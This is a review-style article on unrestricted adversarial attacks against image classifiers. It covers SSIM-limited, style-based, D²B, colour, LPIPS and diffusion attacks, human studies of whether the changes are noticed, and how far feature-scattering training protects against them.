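### Small pixel changes and small visible changes

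A small pixel change can alter what a picture shows. Hameed and György ran PGD with a limit of 20/255, under 8% of the pixel range, on a network trained with a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. The attack made some photographs of aeroplanes and deer look like a frog, a dog or a bird, and a change of label for such an image is arguably not an error.

Large pixel changes can also leave an image's meaning unchanged. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCOOTER* that a background wall looks natural in many colours, while a face or the sky does not. Recolouring the wall could change thousands of pixels by 100 levels each.

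Hameed and György also give an example where pixel distance doesn't distinguish a good adversarial image from a bad one. Two attacks changed the same handwritten 3 by almost the same amount, whether measured by the largest pixel change, the Euclidean distance or the sum of all changes. The digit is nearly destroyed in one result but still easy to read in the other.

They used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to separate such cases. It compares the average brightness of two images, μ, and then their patterns of light and dark, using the variances σ² and the covariance:

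$$\text{SSIM}(x, x') = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\,\text{cov}(x,x') + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2}$$

Identical images have an SSIM of 1. With pixels between 0 and 1, the small constants are C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. If an image has an average value of 0.5, brightening every pixel by 0.1 changes it by about 25 levels, three times the usual pixel limit, but lowers SSIM only to 0.98. If the image is also fairly smooth, with a standard deviation of 0.05, random noise of plus or minus 8 levels stays within the limit but lowers SSIM to 0.86.

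SSIM has blind spots too. It can't handle rotations or shifts, which people barely notice.

### The feature-scattering network under SSIM attacks

Hameed and György's attack raises the margin loss until the network misclassifies the image. Penalty terms push each of SSIM's two factors towards a minimum value, 0.99 for CIFAR-10, and their weight increases while the image is below it. The penalties don't guarantee that the image reaches this minimum, so the final image can still have a low SSIM.

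On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded every time against Zhang and Wang's released network. Only 0.65% of the adversarial images had a structural similarity (SSIM) below 0.7, so the network's accuracy is under 1% even if the attacker must keep SSIM at 0.7 or higher. Attacks within the usual pixel limit have only reduced its accuracy to about 36%.

The elastic-net attack also breaks this network, but 4.5% of its successful images had an SSIM below 0.7. The SSIM attack's advantage grows as the minimum allowed SSIM rises. At a minimum of 0.9, it succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than the elastic-net attack, and the relative improvement that Hameed and György report implies success rates of roughly 90% and 70%, respectively.

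The network's misleading gradients gave it no lasting protection against the SSIM attack. This attack follows gradients of the margin loss, as several of the failed attacks did, but it can take 1,000 steps for each of nine settings of the loss weight and has no limit on pixel changes.

This is the most direct evidence about feature scattering and visible change, but the attack also succeeded on every image for Mądry and colleagues' network and for the adversarial training that needs less computation. The minimum SSIM of 0.7 is Hameed and György's own judgement of when a CIFAR-10 image stays recognisable, and they ran no study with other people. They also concede that the changes are visible even in images with an SSIM above 0.95. They found that the feature-scattering network misclassifies altered images whose subject is usually still clear.

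PGD normally returns the image from its last step, though an earlier step may already have fooled the network with less damage. Choosing the successful step with the highest SSIM also raised the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points across the three defences when the minimum SSIM was 0.8.

A cruder direct test limits how many pixels an attack can change, but not how much it can change each one. *Perceptual Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that an attack allowed to alter ten pixels succeeded against feature scattering more than half the time. Ten pixels make up less than 1% of a 32×32 image, though the changes may be easy to spot. The paper, which proposes a rival defence, attributes the failure to a general weakness of adversarial training against attacks unlike those used in training.

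### How the feature-space attack changes style

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) changes an image's style instead of its pixels. The idea comes from style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painter such as van Gogh. An early layer of an image network produces channels, each a grid of numbers that responds to some pattern. The attack treats the mean and standard deviation of each channel as style, and the arrangement of high and low values within it as content.

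It needs two networks besides the one under attack. The encoder is the first few layers of VGG-19, a standard image classifier, and the decoder turns the encoder's channels back into an image. Xu and colleagues train the decoder on pairs of images from the same class:

1. Encode both images.
2. Rescale each channel of the first image so that it has the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the second.
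3. Decode the result into an image.
4. Adjust the decoder so that this image, when encoded again, has the first image's content and the second image's style.

The assumption is that two pictures of the same class share their content and differ only in style. This is roughly true at best, because two photographs of dogs can differ in breed, pose and background, and some of that difference will end up in the means and standard deviations.

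To attack an image, Xu and colleagues keep the encoder and decoder fixed and adjust only the style. For channel c with values B and mean μ, the new values are

$$B'_c = a_c\,(B_c - \mu_c) + b_c\,\mu_c$$

where a and b lie between 1/1.5 and 1.5 for an untargeted attack. A channel with values 2, 4 and 6 has a mean of 4. With a = 0.8 and b = 1.5 it becomes 4.4, 6 and 7.6, which is brighter overall and slightly flatter but has the same order and relative spacing.

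The attack optimises a and b so that the target network misclassifies the decoded image. A second term in the loss penalises images whose re-encoded channels differ from the intended ones. PGD's usual sign steps damaged the content too much, so Xu and colleagues capped the size of the gradients and used Adam, a common optimiser. On CIFAR-10, the encoder's last layer has 128 channels, so the attacker controls 256 numbers, compared with 3,072 pixel values in an ordinary attack.

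In a second version, the attacker supplies several example images, and the new style must be a blend of their styles. The two versions performed similarly.

### Results on hardened networks

Xu and colleagues used three datasets and seven models, and tested the attack against five defences and two detectors. None of the defences was feature scattering, so the results below are only indirect evidence about it. The SVHN defence, which their table calls "Adaption", is adversarial training combined with domain adaptation. The results are accuracies in per cent, and "decoder only" means that the image went through the encoder and decoder with its style unchanged.

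| Defence | Dataset | No attack | PGD | Decoder only | Feature-space attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain adaptation | SVHN | 84.84 | 52.84 | 84.81 | 2.56 |
| Ordinary adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 77.84 | 41.43 | 77.35 | 7.05 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.97 | 54.02 | 84.01 | 8.64 |
| PixelDP | CIFAR-10 | 44.3 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature denoising | ImageNet | 51.25 | 12.50 | 54.00 | 1.25 |

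PixelDP adds noise inside the network to provide a provable guarantee against small changes. Feature denoising adds layers that smooth the network's internal values during adversarial training. The style attack reduced the feature-denoising network's accuracy to 1.25%, the most striking figure in the paper, but untargeted PGD had already reduced it to 12.50%. The TRADES result is more informative because that network withstood PGD on 54% of images but the style attack on fewer than 9%.

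The decoder column shows that accuracy hardly changed on the decoder's images when there was no attack, so poor image quality does not explain the networks' failures under attack.

Reconstruction error also complicates the paper's claim about large pixel changes. Against the ordinary adversarially trained network, the largest pixel change was about 69 levels for the attack and about 48 for decoding alone. On ImageNet, decoding alone produced a largest change of about 224 levels, slightly more than the untargeted attack did. The group's poster, *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, uses an image with a largest change of 225 levels to show how far the attack goes, but most of that change could be reconstruction error at a few sharp edges. Euclidean distance is a better guide. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 1.85 for decoding alone to 4.08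 for the attack.

One of the two detectors flagged 99.61% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 but only 0.04% of feature-space images. The other, on the same kind of network, flagged 11.32% of PGD images and 5.42% of feature-space images. The second detector already missed most PGD images, so its failure on feature-space images is little further evidence that the attack evades detection.

To test whether the altered images look natural, Xu and colleagues showed people each original beside its altered version for three seconds and asked which was realistic. People chose the altered one 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell. That figure is an average over several attack strengths against an ordinary ResNet-50, which takes little style change to fool. In a separate comparison on a hardened network, 60% preferred PGD's images to the feature-space ones, though PGD succeeded less often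 (58% against 88%).

Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, turn the method into a black-box attack. They optimise the style change on networks they have access to, raising its limit in stages until a separate validation network gives the true class a low probability. Each image then gets roughly the smallest change likely to work on an unseen network. They report that the images also transfer well to adversarially trained networks. An attack of this kind would avoid feature scattering's misleading gradients.

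### D²B limits changes inside a network

The same group soon criticised its own attack in *D2B* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2020), writing that people easily spot images altered by the feature-space attack once it is strong enough to succeed 80% of the time. Changing a channel's mean affects the whole picture, and one example shows a cat covered in a faint checkerboard.

Their replacement, the deep distribution bound (D²B), changes pixels directly, without a decoder. It limits how far those changes can shift the values inside a reference network, which can be different from the network under attack.

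D²B limits how far each internal unit can move in quantiles, where a unit's quantile is the share of training images on which it has a lower value. A fixed limit on the values themselves works badly because a change of 0.5 may be large for one unit and trivial for another. Suppose a unit's values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the limit is 10 percentage points. If the unit's value is 0, it is at the 50th percentile and can move only between −0.25 and 0.25. If its value is 1.28, it is at the 90th percentile and can fall to 0.84 or rise to the top of its range. The attack can therefore strengthen features that are already strong in the image, and Xu and colleagues found that its changes cluster around existing edges and textures.

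The attack applies the limit at a point in the network where the values are roughly normally distributed and all the information passes through. In a residual network, this point is just after a block's main output is added to its shortcut and before the activation function, which would turn every negative value into zero. Limiting only the main output leaves the shortcut unconstrained and produces unnatural images.

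To enforce the limit, the attack adds a penalty for each unit:

$$\text{penalty} = 10^5 \times \left(\frac{\text{change in the unit's value}}{\text{largest change allowed}}\right)^{200}$$

The penalty is about 0.00007 when the unit has changed by 90% of the allowed amount and about 13,000 at 99%, so the unit can change almost freely until it is close to the limit.

The main test used an adversarially trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet. An attack succeeded only if the true class dropped out of the network's top five predictions. The baseline attack was iterated FGSM with a pixel limit of about 10. Each quantile limit, such as "40%", is a percentage of the average quantile change that the baseline caused.

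| Attack | Success rate | Largest pixel change, in levels | Euclidean distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated FGSM | 58% | 10 | 14.5 |
| D²B, 10% | 61% | 28 | 6.7 |
| D²B, 20% | 86% | 61 | 15.4 |
| D²B, 40% | 97% | 56 | 21.8 |
| D²B, 50% | 98% | 66 | 27.1 |

The first two attacks had similar success rates, but D²B changed the images less than half as much overall and concentrated the changes in fewer places. A limit of 10 on the change to each pixel would have ruled out the D²B images and allowed the others.

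In a study that showed people pairs of images for five seconds, they mistook D²B's images at the 40% setting for the real ones 41% of the time, compared with 35% for the feature-space attack and 30% for iterated FGSM. Against a normally trained ResNet-50, a looser D²B setting reached 50%, the level of guessing. The study had 246 participants for 41 settings, or about six per setting, so differences of five or six points may be noise. Xu and colleagues didn't test either D²B or the feature-space attack on models trained with feature scattering.

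### Colour and texture

Some attacks change an image's colours. The HSV attack tries random shifts to the hue and saturation of the whole image, leaving brightness unchanged, until one fools the classifier. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that changes both colour and lighting. The colour form of the semantic attack, cAdv, removes an image's colour and uses a colourisation network to add misleading colours. Another form changes texture. Natural Color Fool divides the image into regions, such as wall or grass, and gives each one colours that are common for that kind of region.

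These attacks usually preserve shapes, so the object tends to stay identifiable, but the colours can be absurd. When Xu and colleagues compared attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, 79% of people preferred the feature-space images to the HSV images, and 67% preferred them to the images from the semantic attack.

### Limits set by a learned perceptual distance

Another approach uses a neural network to measure visible change. The learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, passes the original and altered images through a trained network such as AlexNet and measures the distance between their internal feature maps. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS correlates well with human judgement across several kinds of adversarial change. The paper introduced two attacks designed to keep the altered image within an LPIPS limit. One takes gradient steps and projects the image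 back inside the limit, as PGD does, and the other adds a penalty for exceeding it.

Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of the second attack to make its training images. For 32.5% of images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the trained network withstood all of five attacks that training had not included. Training within a pixel limit gave 0.5%, and training within a Euclidean limit gave 12.3%.

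Feature scattering also compares the features of clean and perturbed images, but it increases the distance between them within a limit on pixel changes, whereas perceptual training limits the feature distance and raises the classification loss within that limit.

Pixel-limited training can provide some robustness to LPIPS attacks. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), adding a penalty on how much a network's features vary under small perturbations also improved CIFAR-10 accuracy under both LPIPS attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for robustness to several attacks at once, counts an image as broken if either attack succeeds.

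LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an LPIPS limit is only as reliable as that network. *R-LPIPS* (2023) shows that small adversarial changes can mislead LPIPS, and makes it more resistant through adversarial training with a limit on pixel changes.

### Diffusion-based attacks

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) describes itself as the first study of natural-looking adversarial images made this way. More recent attacks differ mainly in how they steer the process. After each normal denoising step, *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the target network's gradient to nudge the image towards a chosen wrong label. If the result has to resemble a particular photograph, *ScoreAdv* also guides the content with a map of that photograph's important regions.

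The steering can degrade the image. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats visual consistency and attack strength as conflicting goals and optimises them in two stages. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026) continued work on black-box versions. Black-box attacks would be more interesting to try on feature scattering, since gradient steering could have the same problem as PGD.

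### Whether people notice, and whether the class survives

The main objection to all these attacks is that, without a limit on pixel changes, the altered image may no longer look natural or even show the same thing. If it doesn't, misclassifying it is little evidence of a weakness in the network.

Fazlija and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether people notice the changes. They used three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255. After passing checks for colour vision and comprehension, 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

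| Attack | Kind | Success rate | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSV | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if they could show that people's average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. No attack met this standard, and the smallest gap was 1.1, for AdvPP. AdvPP also fooled the network least often, while Natural Color Fool fooled it most often and had the lowest rating. Automated measures of image quality were a poor substitute for human ratings, and a score combining these measures ranked Natural Color Fool first.

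These results look much worse than Xu and colleagues' 41.9%, but the studies used different tasks and target networks. Xu and colleagues attacked a network that was easy to fool and gave participants three seconds to pick the more realistic of two images. Fazlija and colleagues told participants what kinds of alteration to expect and attacked a hardened network, which probably requires larger changes to the images. They didn't include the feature-space attack or D²B. Their results still make it hard to accept that an attack on a hardened network is invisible just because its inventors found the images convincing.

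An attack can expose a network's error even when people can see that the image has been altered. If a photograph of a lizard has turned an odd shade of red, people can still see a lizard, and a network that calls it something else is wrong.

A change of class is more serious, and none of these human studies measured it. Fazlija and colleagues' definition requires people to give the altered image the same label as the original, but their participants judged only whether it looked modified. This omission matters most for ACA, which they describe as producing entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract main object. People may also label some of its successful images differently, and asking them to name the object would settle whether they do.

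### Why feature scattering need not protect against changes of style

The word "feature" means different things in "feature scattering" and "feature-space attack". Zhang and Wang's feature scattering uses the network's own final scores, ten numbers per image on CIFAR-10. The feature-space attack changes 256 means and standard deviations in an early layer of another network. Pushing the scores apart does not guarantee that the training images will vary in colour, contrast or texture.

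The pixel limit makes this even less likely, because the network never trains on anything like a repainted wall or the 69-level changes that the feature-space attack made to CIFAR-10 images.

Xu and colleagues tested how far protection against one kind of attack extends to others. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in four ways and tested each resulting network against four attacks. The table shows the attacks' success rates, so lower numbers mean a better defence. The limit on PGD's perturbations was 8/255 in training and 4/255 in testing.

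| Training | Feature-space | HSV | Semantic | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD images | 94.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| Semantic-attack images | 95.7% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Feature-space images | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Training on PGD images more than halved PGD's success rate but barely affected the feature-space attack, and the HSV attack succeeded slightly more often than before. Training on feature-space images helped against the HSV attack and, modestly, against the feature-space attack itself, but left the network almost defenceless against PGD. A deeper network lowered the feature-space attack's success rate to 66.4%. Xu and colleagues call the whole experiment preliminary.

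Feature scattering's results would probably be more like those in the PGD row, since its training images obey the same pixel limit, but nobody appears to have tested this. Such a test should use more than one version of the feature-space attack, because the attack takes its gradient from the target network, and high accuracy under it could again overstate robustness.

Training on style changes seems to help networks handle them. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* perturbs feature means and variances inside the network during training and reports better accuracy on images in unfamiliar styles, though natural variation is an easier test than a deliberate attack. *StyleAT* (2026) trains face-recognition networks on style attacks and, separately, on adversarial images with limited pixel changes, because some style attacks also introduce small pixel perturbations.
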